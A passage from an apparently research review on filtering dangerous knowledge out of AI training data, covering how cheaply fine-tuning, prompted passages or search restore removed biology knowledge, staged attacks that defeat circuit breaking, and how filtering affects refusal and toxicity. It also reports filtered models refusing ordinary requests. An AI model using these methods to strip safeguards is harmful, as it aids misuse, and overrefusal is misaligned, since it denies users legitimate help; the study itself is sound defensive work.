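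The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had left out, checking at intervals whether each model had caught up with the unfiltered one of the same size. The slowest recovery, in a model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 GPU-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The ability to predict the effects of mutations recovered sooner, which works out at $16 to $23.

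Those figures are for the hardest cases. Models with 650 million weights were slowest to recover on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and viruses that biologists have not classified. Recovery on proteins from pathogens on biosecurity control lists took only about a third as much computing, and recovery on other proteins from human-infecting viruses was complete by the first check. The attack also made these models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of what they had regained on viruses.

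The study could overestimate or underestimate the effort needed to restore the knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, with much less training than the original ESM-2 models received. Longer training would probably have widened the gap that an attacker has to close. They also tried only one kind of attack, and another may take less effort. They did not test whether a model could help someone cause harm.

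In computing costs, then, undoing ignorance is not much more expensive than undoing refusal. The West Point article put the cost of removing refusal at under $200 for a text model ten times the size of O'Brien and colleagues'. The claim that teaching a model a missing subject is costly would have to rest on the size of future models or the difficulty of finding the right text.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

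Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning to catch up with the baseline, relative to the compute spent on pretraining them. This was true of both filtered models and models unlearned with RMU, but the relative amount of fine-tuning fell faster for RMU, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning grew with model size.

The table shows how many PubMed tokens it took to bring models of four sizes level with the baseline, as reported by Glarou and Jaggi. The figures in brackets are the token counts as a share of the pretraining text, at their rate of about 20 tokens per weight.

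| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million (0.006%) | 0.16 million (0.007%) | 0.39 million (0.017%) |
| 224 million | 0.12 million (0.003%) | 0.18 million (0.004%) | 0.47 million (0.010%) |
| 521 million | 0.12 million (0.001%) | 0.18 million (0.002%) | 1.58 million (0.015%) |
| 1 billion | 0.10 million (0.0005%) | 0.23 million (0.001%) | 2.09 million (0.010%) |

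For document filtering, the number of tokens needed hardly changed as models grew, while the share fell more than tenfold. Larger models therefore took relatively less to restore, as Rathi and Radford found. For suppression during pretraining, the tokens needed rose fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, enough to keep the share roughly steady. These trends are somewhat uncertain because the largest model was trained with weaker suppression and stricter token filtering.

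Maiwald and colleagues report that the share of pretraining tokens needed to recover filtered knowledge grew with the size of their protein models. They note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, who reported the opposite trend.

Much of the conflict comes from how the teams set their training budgets. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, gave larger models more text, in proportion to their number of weights. If every model needs the same 100,000 tokens to recover, those tokens are a smaller share of the training text for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of text, so the share can rise only if the number of tokens needed to recover rises.

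But the budgets cannot explain everything, because the number of tokens did rise in proteins and did not in Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, since larger models learn more from each example. They did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. The two effects pull against each other:

$$\text{tokens needed} \approx \frac{\text{gap to the baseline}}{\text{average gain per token}}$$

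The gap grew faster than the gain in the protein models, while the two grew at roughly the same rate in the medical models with document filtering. Suppression during pretraining slowed each gain, which is why the effort needed to restore the knowledge rose so steeply.

The protein trend is also less certain for the largest models than it looks. Maiwald and colleagues report the computing required, which converts to between 0.26 and 0.39 billion tokens at 150 million weights, 0.92 to 1.05 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. The ranges for the two largest models overlap, partly because the team checked the largest at only four points. The computing required certainly rose between those two models, by at least three times, because each token takes more computing to process in a larger model.

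An attacker pays for computing and text, whatever share of the original training they represent. Larger models therefore cost more to restore even if the number of tokens stays the same. If a model used all of a trillion weights for every token, O'Brien and colleagues' attack would take about 1,500 card-hours and cost around $7,500. That would rule out a hobbyist with one graphics card, but not a small company or a criminal group with money. These figures are extrapolated from a model with 6.9 billion weights, the largest filtered text model in these studies, and Rathi and Radford call for tests on larger models.

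Developers can also increase resistance to fine-tuning by choosing when to suppress a subject. Glarou and Jaggi tried starting suppression after 60% of pretraining instead of at the beginning, with the same number of suppression steps. In a model with 521 million weights, this raised the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge from about 13.5 to 16 times the amount needed after document filtering, but it did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. Stronger suppression helped up to a point, beyond which it harmed general ability with little further gain. Larger models could take more suppression for the same general harm. If that continues, the method would become more useful as models grow. But even in the most resistant model at the largest size, fine-tuning still restored the knowledge with about 0.01% as much text as the model had seen in pretraining.

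### Whether good text is the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's main problem will be getting good text rather than computing power. They suggest that assembling the text could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times as much as the $50 run. The estimate relies on the $200,000 cost of the WMDP project, which is a loose guide because that money paid for exam questions.

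The amount of text needed may also be small. The papers O'Brien and colleagues used average about 6,000 tokens each, so the 100,000 tokens that undid document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would amount to about 16 papers. Suppression raised the number to about 340. Glarou and Jaggi's endpoint was lenient, and matching the baseline on an exam would probably take more text. Still, collecting a few hundred articles from a public index is not much of an obstacle.

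A stronger objection is that a filter can only remove text the developer has collected, which in these studies came from public web pages and scientific papers. The unfiltered baseline learned the subject from that material, so an attacker needs no secret text to bring a filtered model up to the same level. Text that was never on the public web could be very expensive to obtain, but the baseline had not seen it either, so that expense is not a result of filtering.

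The argument for filtering is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of picking out the relevant documents. Most of what O'Brien and colleagues removed was probably harmless, even after filtering by keyword. An attacker without training in the field may not know which papers matter, or whether the restored model's answers are right. The researchers did not face this problem, because they attacked with the same collection the question writers had drawn from. Someone with a badly chosen collection might spend the same $50 and get much less for it. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed, and a ready-sorted collection would spare an attacker much of this work.

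One person may be able to restore the knowledge for everyone else. People already share thousands of models whose refusals they have removed, and nothing technical would stop them from sharing a model with restored knowledge, or the text they used to restore it. The difficulty of getting good data would then do little to stop anyone after the first attacker.

The difficulty of finding data is an even weaker safeguard for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate, but acknowledge that this might not be fair for other kinds of model. They also note that some attackers may lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

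Their results nevertheless give some support to controlling data. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, the models got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the others. A model does not seem to readily make up for a missing family by using sequences from related ones. Restricting access to new sequences from a particularly dangerous family could therefore limit what an attacker could restore. But the protection would be narrow. When Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses, the family their models knew best, out of the fine-tuning data, performance on the remaining viruses recovered at about the same cost as before.

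## When the missing knowledge is supplied in the prompt or by search

A user can give a model knowledge it lacks without fine-tuning, by pasting it into the prompt or letting a search tool fetch it. Neither method changes the weights, so neither requires the expense or skill of fine-tuning. An attacker who can only send prompts may therefore get around a safeguard that an attacker with the weights would have to fine-tune the model to undo.

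A model might also work out the missing knowledge from related subjects that the filter left in the training data. Researchers have directly tested pasting passages into the prompt, but they have much less evidence about search and almost none about this kind of inference.

### Why removing knowledge may not remove the ability

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) make the general argument that knowledge removed from a model can return through the prompt, which they call "ununlearning". They count any information available to the model as knowledge, whether it is in the weights, the prompt or documents the model can retrieve, and unlearning changes only the weights. Their definition of ununlearning includes knowledge the model never learned, so the argument also covers models trained on filtered data.

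Let *M* be the original model, *M′* the same model after unlearning, and *x* a request on the forbidden subject. The claim is that an attacker can find some text *p* to put in front of the request so that

$$M'(p + x) \approx M(x)$$

The model that lacks the knowledge, given the right text, then answers much as the original would have.

In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who doesn't want the model to discuss tigers removes everything it has learned about them. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can restore the concept by defining a tiger in one sentence. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and then the model would no longer understand zebras.

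Privacy researchers define perfect unlearning of a topic, such as tigers, as matching a model that never saw a word about it. If one sentence in a prompt gives that model the missing knowledge, a better unlearning method won't help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users send and what the model replies for as long as the model is in use. They expect filtering to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a user can split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. A user may also learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

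Shumailov and colleagues based their argument on small invented examples and ran no experiment. One sentence is enough to explain a tiger to the model because it already has all the other knowledge it needs. Explaining a whole branch of biology would take far more text, and the argument does not establish how much.

Prompts can hold more text than they used to. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, accepts a million tokens in one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks average about 6,000 tokens, so roughly 160 of them would fit. The full collection would fill about 150 such prompts. An attacker therefore still has to choose which papers to include, though much less carefully than with a short prompt.

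### Answering with the passage in front of it

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simplest version of the objection on their own models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the papers their filter was meant to remove and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to meet three conditions:

1. It has one correct answer, which an expert would know without any help.
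2. A non-expert would find it hard without the abstract.
3. A non-expert would find it trivial with the abstract.

The models answered the questions both from memory (closed-book) and with the abstract in the prompt (open-book). From memory, the filtered model did little better than guessing, but with the abstract it came close to the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights but had done almost nothing to stop the model from using them when they were in the prompt.

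Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject, did badly even when given an abstract containing the answer. The abstract is itself about the forbidden subject, so it triggers the disruption.

The filtered model fell slightly short, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model may do best when it can combine what it has read with what it already knows. If so, ignorance might protect better against harder text than this experiment suggests, but nobody has tested that. The questions required only a fact stated in a short abstract. Understanding a full methods section requires the field's vocabulary and conventions, and a filter removes many of the documents that would teach them.

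The models were also small and had not been trained to follow instructions. A larger model would probably understand the supplied text better, and a modern assistant has had much more training in answering from documents. Both differences would tend to help the attacker.

### Fine-tuning and a passage together

Filtering and circuit breaking seem to compensate for each other's weaknesses, so O'Brien and colleagues tried a staged attack, fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract. The attack defeated all their defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

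Their other results make the reason fairly clear. Fine-tuning, even on harmless text, quickly undoes circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can still use text it is given. Filtering helps mainly because an attacker needs a lot of good text to teach the model the subject, but that hardly matters when the attacker can supply one relevant passage at a time instead. The fine-tuning stage may need no text on the forbidden subject.

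An attacker needs the weights for this, or a provider that sells fine-tuning and doesn't restore its safeguards afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think that mainly well-resourced groups can tamper with the largest open-weight models, but anyone who downloads an altered copy then needs only the passage. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models.)

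O'Brien and colleagues call the staged attack a possible weak point of layered defences. They would like a method that stops a model from reasoning about a subject and survives changes to the weights, but they do not have one.

### Search tools and agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. An agent with a search tool doesn't depend on the user to supply the passage. Whether it gets to a right answer depends on two things, which can be written as

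$$P(\text{right answer}) = f \times g$$

where *f* is the probability that the right text reaches the prompt and *g* is the probability that the model uses it correctly once it is there. O'Brien and colleagues compare their open-book test to a search that always succeeds, with no misleading or contradictory pages among the results. In other words, they fixed *f* at 1 and measured *g* on easy questions.

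Ignorance could lower *f* when a model uses a real search engine. A model trained without a field's technical terms may write poor queries and fail to distinguish sound papers from bad ones. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter around such terms, so their models should be poor at choosing them for a search. But an agent can start with a general article, pick up the vocabulary and search again, and a user who knows a few terms can supply them. The filtered models had no search tool in these experiments, so *f* is unknown. It will also vary by subject, because even a clumsy query can easily find a fact that appears on hundreds of pages.

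Other work on agents provides suggestive but indirect evidence. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found that models often fail to behave safely once they have retrieval tools. This finding concerns what a model is willing to do with the pages it finds, and the study did not test filtered training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, relies on the same study for its reasonable warning that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

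A company that hosts its model can partly control what outside information reaches the model. It can choose which sites the search tool may open and screen the pages that come back. Pasting a dangerous passage into the prompt gets around the model's ignorance, but it can also make the attempt easier to notice, because the company can see the passage, whereas a question that draws on the model's own knowledge can look innocent.

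Anyone can connect a downloaded model to any search tool in private. Tse and colleagues point out that changing where and how a model is used can greatly alter its risk even if its capabilities stay the same. Because developers of open-weight models cannot control this, the paper wants them to leave a wider safety margin when they evaluate a model before release. Testing a filtered model from memory alone is therefore too lenient. Evaluators should also give it documents and a search tool. OpenAI allowed browsing in its worst-case test of gpt-oss.

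### Working it out from what the filter left

The model could relearn "tiger" from the user's sentence because it still knew "cat" and "striped". A sufficiently capable model might not need the sentence. When O'Brien announced the filtering study on the forum LessWrong in 2025, one commenter argued that a model that had never read about a weapon might still design one from general physics and chemistry if the user described what the device should do without naming it. The model might not have to invent much, because news reports, fiction and ordinary engineering texts contain what the commenter called "shadows" of the missing knowledge.

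The commenter admitted that rebuilding a body of knowledge is a kind of innovation, and that language models had been bad at innovation. But if they became good at it, the commenter argued, the only remedy would be to remove general scientific knowledge or weaken the model's general reasoning, and either would make the model far less useful. Another commenter in the same thread thought that a model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge could not be very smart.

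O'Brien and colleagues ran no test of this kind. They asked for facts directly, and nobody asked the same questions indirectly. The evidence has to come from cases where someone filtered a subject out of the training data and then checked how much ability remained, and that evidence is hard to interpret.

One such case is Anthropic's experiment with filtering out text about weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, counted from the level of random guessing:

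$$\text{reduction} = \frac{\text{unfiltered score} - \text{filtered score}}{\text{unfiltered score} - \text{guessing score}}$$

For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 55%, a filtered model would score 45%, keeping two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

For the strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues, the same calculation gives a reduction of 47% on the Robust multiple-choice questions and 100% on the Verified Cloze questions, which hide the answer choices. A model that could readily rebuild the missing biology from general knowledge should have done better than guessing on the Cloze questions too. Most of the performance that the filtered models kept on the multiple-choice questions was probably skill at spotting likely answers. That skill may also explain some of what remained in Anthropic's test, as may documents that the filter missed.

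Small models seem to be poor at this sort of inference. The models that Rathi and Radford trained with medical data filtered out gave absurd explanations of botulism, and Maiwald and colleagues found that protein models did not readily use related virus families to make up for a missing one. But these models had at most a few billion weights, too few to expect much reasoning.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a far larger model, in the class of three trillion weights. Moonshot said it removed hacking material from the training text and from the practice tasks in which the model learns by trial and reward, but kept general coding skills. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified the results and that the filtered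 model still did better than its predecessor.

The filtered model failed twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, but it lost only about a tenth of its successes. This is a weak result for a safeguard meant to make a model unable to help. Moonshot's more modest aim is not to release open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability, and a model can meet that aim while being very good at hacking.

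One explanation is that breaking into software takes mostly the same skills as writing it, so a model that can program well can work out the rest. O'Brien had thought offensive security might be hard to separate from ordinary software engineering, though he had expected the same of biology before he tried it.

The other explanation is that the model was never ignorant. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed the material from its mid-training text (the more specialised text near the end of pretraining) and from the practice tasks. If the earlier and much larger part of pretraining still contained writing about security, the model would have learned from that. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering late worked much less well than filtering from the start. Filtering earlier would solve the problem only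 if this explanation is right, and the published scores are not enough to tell which one is.

### What the model adds for someone who has the text

O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. On this view, safety depends on how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it, and an attacker who can put a dangerous passage in the prompt already has that passage.

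The questions in the open-book test were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so anyone able to paste it into the prompt could have answered them without a model. The test shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using text it is given, but only for questions where the user doesn't need the model's help.

The reply depends on what kind of help the attacker needs, which the formula for search makes easier to see. Let *f* now be the chance that the attacker obtains the right text, and *g* the chance that the attacker turns it into something that works, using whatever help is available. The numbers below are invented.

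| Attacker has | *f* | *g* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% |
| A search engine and an ignorant model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% |
| A search engine and a model that knows the subject | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27% |

The footnote assumes that *g* is the same with or without the model. If so, an attacker with the ignorant model would succeed 5% of the time, as often as with the search engine alone. But if the model helps interpret the text, it raises *g* and triples the attacker's chances, even though the model didn't already know the subject. In this example, ignorance removes 12 of the 22 percentage points that the knowledgeable model would have added and leaves the other 10.

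So the reply is good when the attacker lacks a fact but weak when the attacker lacks an ability. Someone who doesn't know a number can look it up, but searching may not help someone who has collected twenty papers that disagree, or whose attempt has failed for an unknown reason. A model could compare the papers, explain the terms in plain language, suggest what went wrong and propose the next thing to try. It could also save a great deal of time, even for an expert who could do all of this alone.

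A model can be useful even when the information it needs can be found by search. For example, the documentation for most programming tools is free online, but programmers still hand work to agents, because an agent reads the documentation, writes the program, runs it and fixes the errors. The more of this work agents can do, the weaker the footnote's reply becomes. It was more persuasive in 2025, when most people used models to answer questions, than it is for a model that can carry out long tasks.

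Ignorance can still be a safeguard when the missing knowledge is supplied. A model without a background in the subject may misread the papers or give bad advice when an experiment fails, which would lower *g* as well as *f*. To measure this, researchers would have to give people or agents a harmless but difficult task in the missing subject, along with all the relevant papers, and compare the results with a filtered and an unfiltered model. The multiple-choice tests described here don't measure performance on such tasks.

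### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Another reply is that published text is not enough for any reader, because people learn much laboratory skill directly from each other. A written method may leave out how a mixture should look at each stage or which step usually goes wrong, so a reader who follows it exactly can still fail.

This is a sensible reason to doubt that any chatbot turns a beginner into a competent weapon maker, but a poor argument for choosing an ignorant model over an unfiltered one. If know-how appears in no document, an unfiltered model hasn't seen it in training either, so neither model can pass it on, and the estimated danger from both should be lower.

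The importance of tacit knowledge may even slightly weaken the case for filtering. A model that cannot look up a practical technique could still help someone discover it by suggesting causes for a failure and ways to test them. This draws on general laboratory practice and statistics, which a filter aimed at dangerous subjects deliberately leaves in. However, much supposedly unwritten advice appears in forum posts, theses and video transcripts, and a filter that finds these pages would remove information an attacker cannot easily get from published papers. The WMDP test includes a category of questions that touches on tacit knowledge, but choosing between four written answers is an odd way to measure it.

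### A library for trusted users

If a model can use text that it is given, a company can decide who gets the text. O'Brien and colleagues propose databases for trusted users on this basis. A virologist's account and a stranger's account would run on the same ignorant model, but only the virologist's would have a library of dual-use material, meaning material with both harmless and harmful uses.

The arrangement addresses a common complaint about filtering. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with fixed capabilities. Rathi and Radford see a related difficulty with dual-use information, where a developer cares less about what a model has learned than about what it will do for a particular user. They still think filtering is safer because the methods applied after pretraining are so weak. Their plan for vetted users requires a second model, but a library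 needs only one. The company can also add documents, see which ones a user consulted or withdraw access without any training.

If the library holds published papers, it offers little protection, because an untrusted user can find the same papers and paste them into the prompt. The company then has to rely on screening prompts again. A library would give more protection for material that is not public or takes a lot of work to assemble. Even an index of which public papers matter could be worth restricting, for the same reason that O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents their filter had removed.

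Trusted users may also find the library a poor substitute for a model that knows the field. The filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one when it had the right abstract for an easy question. But a researcher rarely knows which document holds the answer, and often wants the model to notice a connection between several. It is unknown how well a filtered model does that, even with an excellent library.

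Once an open-weight model is running on someone else's computer, its developer can't filter the prompts or search results it receives. The developer can control only what the model learns before release.

But filtering also harms legitimate users less because the model can still use text they supply. A hospital or university doesn't have to retrain a downloaded model to fill the gaps. Even a small clinic with no one who can fine-tune a model could include a vaccine guideline or textbook chapter with its question, and should get an answer almost as good as an unfiltered model's, at least when the answer is in the text.

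## Whether a model can refuse well in a field it does not know

A model that can use a supplied passage in a field it never learned still needs to refuse some requests in that field. To do so, it presumably has to recognise which requests are dangerous, and filtering its training data may remove the text that would have taught it this. Kuo and colleagues suspected, from their plot of one small Llama model, that refusal depends heavily on telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 essay by Wu on training antiracist models for a related intuition, that developers do better to teach a model the bad material and then how to respond to it.

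### Training on safe text alone

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with models of 1.7 billion weights. Two classifiers scored web pages for safety from 0 (harmless) to 5, and the researchers kept the higher score. They pretrained one model on all the text, one on only the pages that scored 0, and others on the safe pages plus rewritten versions of the harmful ones. All the models went through much the same post-training, which included examples of refusals.

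Right after post-training, even the model with unfiltered pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests. Its refusals were fragile, though, so the researchers compared the mixtures after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
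| The same, plus rephrased versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals written from pages that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues explain the result in the second row by saying that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The first two rows differ by only five points, though, and the scores measure how well refusals last. A model could learn to refuse well from safe text alone and still lose that ability sooner.

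The larger differences come from text that discusses harm, which need not be harmful itself. In one rephrased page, the caption of a lynching postcard became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals were dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of weapons could probably use such dialogues and articles if the texts left out the technical content. Rephrasing is less suitable because it is designed to keep the facts.

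*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to the first study. All five researchers had worked on that study and they reused its rewritten data, so this is not an independent replication. They pretrained models on safe text and introduced the rewritten data at the start, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, after 60%, or never. Before any post-training, the model that never received it was the most likely to complete a harmful prompt, and the models that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest.

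The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. In one, the added material held only rewritten text and refusals, and in the other it also included harmful pages marked with a warning tag. Neither version had a model trained on ordinary unfiltered text for comparison, so the result supports teaching a model about harm but doesn't show that leaving harmful text out did damage. Sam and colleagues also treat safe-only pretraining as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but *Deep Ignorance* removed only documents related to biological threats, so its filtered models still trained on plenty of text about crime, cruelty and people saying no.

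The timing result is encouraging for filtering. A model that read only safe text for its first 360 billion tokens could still learn about harm from the rest of its training, and it ended up safer than one given the rewritten material from the start. Timing made no noticeable difference against attacks that automatically search for a string of characters to add to a request, unless the model also chose its words using a method that steers away from text resembling flagged pages.

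### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models on raw toxic text, with no tags or rewriting. (The lead author is not the Li of the WMDP test.) They trained models with about a billion weights on some 20 billion tokens of cleaned web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The amount of clean text was the same for every model.

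They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including a prompt asking for respectful language, steering, and DPO, the preference training that developers also use to teach refusal. Steering shifts some of the model's activations away from a "toxic" direction as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on prompts about minority groups, rated out of 100 by an automatic scorer, and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

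| Treatment | Clean text: toxicity | Clean text: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged it more than it damaged the clean model, so the bottom row overstates its advantage. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering (toxicity 16.3, loss 2.65) and the clean model under strong steering (19.8, 2.88), and the 4chan model is still better on both measures. When 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, the benefit under steering began to shrink.

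Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how tidily a model represents a concept. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the model's activations. A model has more concepts than it has independent directions, so the directions must overlap. If *v_i* is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

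A direction's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Three directions spread evenly around a flat plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. Moving the activations a distance *s* along *v_i* changes the reading for concept *j* by *s*(*v_i* · *v_j*), so steering an entangled concept also changes the readings for concepts whose directions overlap with its own. In a tiny artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data began with high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of it.

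Their evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that detect toxic text from the activations did about one percentage point better on average in a model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model, a real but small difference. The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the direction the best classifier used. About 6 of these were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan text.

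This bears on refusal only indirectly. DPO is the treatment closest to refusal training, but the preference data here covered general helpfulness. The closest thing to a jailbreak test attached an automatically found string of characters to each of 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of them against the clean model and 82% against the model with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. This gap of 15 requests between the models could be chance, and the steering also harmed the second model's general ability more.

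### Retesting the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models from Maini and colleagues on harmful answers and found that filtering out harmful text had helped only slightly. Both models had already had post-training. In the same tests, the filtered model was clearly worse than the other at resisting prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with other harmful requests. An automated prompt search and an attack on the activations had little effect on either model.

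The graders marked replies partly on whether the model tried to comply, so the results reflect willingness as well as competence. The prompts with examples may have worked because the filtered model had seen fewer exchanges of that kind and relied more on the pattern in the prompt, but nobody has checked this. Circuit breaking protected both models well, but fine-tuning them to answer harmful requests with plausible nonsense did not.

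Both studies found that filtering for general harmfulness is a poor safeguard, but their detailed results differ. Maini and colleagues found that refusals were less durable in the model trained on safe text when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, whereas the retest found a filtered model slightly more durable when the fine-tuning material was harmful. The models were small and the differences were only a few points, so neither result is conclusive.

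### Refusing questions about medicine

The main opposing evidence comes from models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical data. They fine-tuned their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, to refuse common health questions in a single sentence and answer ordinary requests as usual. They chose ordinary requests worded much like the health questions so that the models could not tell the two apart by style alone. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds, using another model to judge which replies were refusals.

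| Filter used in pretraining | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token filtering by removal | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token filtering by loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its own rate on ordinary requests | Nearly as high as on health questions |

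Ignorance helped the first of these models refuse and impaired the last one's judgement. But if the filtered model refused at twice the rate of the unfiltered one, the unfiltered one can't have refused more than half the time. Its refusal training had therefore worked poorly, and a commercial developer's would leave less room for improvement. The questions also included no jailbreaks.

The failure of document filtering also depends on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model mostly stopped refusing ordinary requests, though it still did slightly worse on medical ones. The model with medical tokens removed again refused far more health questions than the unfiltered model.

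### Familiar and unfamiliar words

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model learns to separate words it trained on from words it did not. A model that has hardly ever seen the word "catheter" can easily learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Toxic writing uses ordinary words offensively, so a model that has read only polite text knows the words and has to judge how someone is using them. If they are right, the toxicity results and the medical results don't conflict.

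The difference between the two kinds of token filtering fits the idea that a model refuses better when a field's words are strange to it. Masking leaves the medical words in view, which makes them less strange than removal does, and the masked model refused no better than the unfiltered one. Document filtering misses stray medical remarks, which perhaps make the words familiar enough that the model has trouble telling which questions to refuse, without teaching it the subject.

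A model that works this way can recognise text from the field but knows very little about the field itself. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the activations of their smallest models, which have 61 million weights, to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease. The classifiers did substantially worse with the token-filtered models than with the unfiltered one, and also worse than with the document-filtered one. The models were about equal when the task was to tell either subject from non-medical text. The gap in telling the two subjects apart might narrow in larger models, since a similar gap in recognising medical text did.

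This is enough for Rathi and Radford, because the model only has to refuse questions it can't answer. It is less satisfactory if a filter removes a whole branch of virology, where some questions come from people making vaccines. A model that refuses because the words are unfamiliar would turn away both vaccine researchers and attackers, and writing the refusal examples more carefully wouldn't help much if the model can't represent the difference. It might also miss a dangerous request written entirely in everyday language.

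### Facts and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues offer a broader explanation for why filtering worked on biology but disappointed on toxicity. They suspect that filtering can build a lasting safeguard against precise knowledge found in only a few training documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to go along with harmful requests. They accept that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to resist it, but only for tendencies like these.

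The biology, medical and toxicity results all fit this hypothesis, but they support it only weakly because it was proposed to reconcile findings that were mostly already known. The retest was designed to check the hypothesis, but only the half about tendencies. The hypothesis may also need qualifying, because Li, Chen and colleagues found that their clean model was less toxic than the others before treatment. Filtering therefore does reduce a tendency at first, but it doesn't seem to make the tendency hard to bring back or easier to train away.

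Some abilities, such as hacking, fall between the two categories. Hacking takes precise knowledge, but much of that knowledge overlaps with ordinary programming and so doesn't come from a small set of documents. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should have only a weak effect on hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro did keep most of its hacking ability, although Moonshot's late filtering could also explain this.

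Whether a model refuses a request for dangerous biology depends on its tendency to help, but the filter mainly affects whether its help is correct. O'Brien and colleagues did not instruction-tune their biology models, so they could not test how well a model that lacks knowledge of a subject learns to refuse questions about it. Such a model might readily attempt an answer and get it wrong. A wrong answer is little use to an attacker, but it could hurt someone with an honest question about food poisoning. The answer might also be correct if the user had pasted in the right paper.

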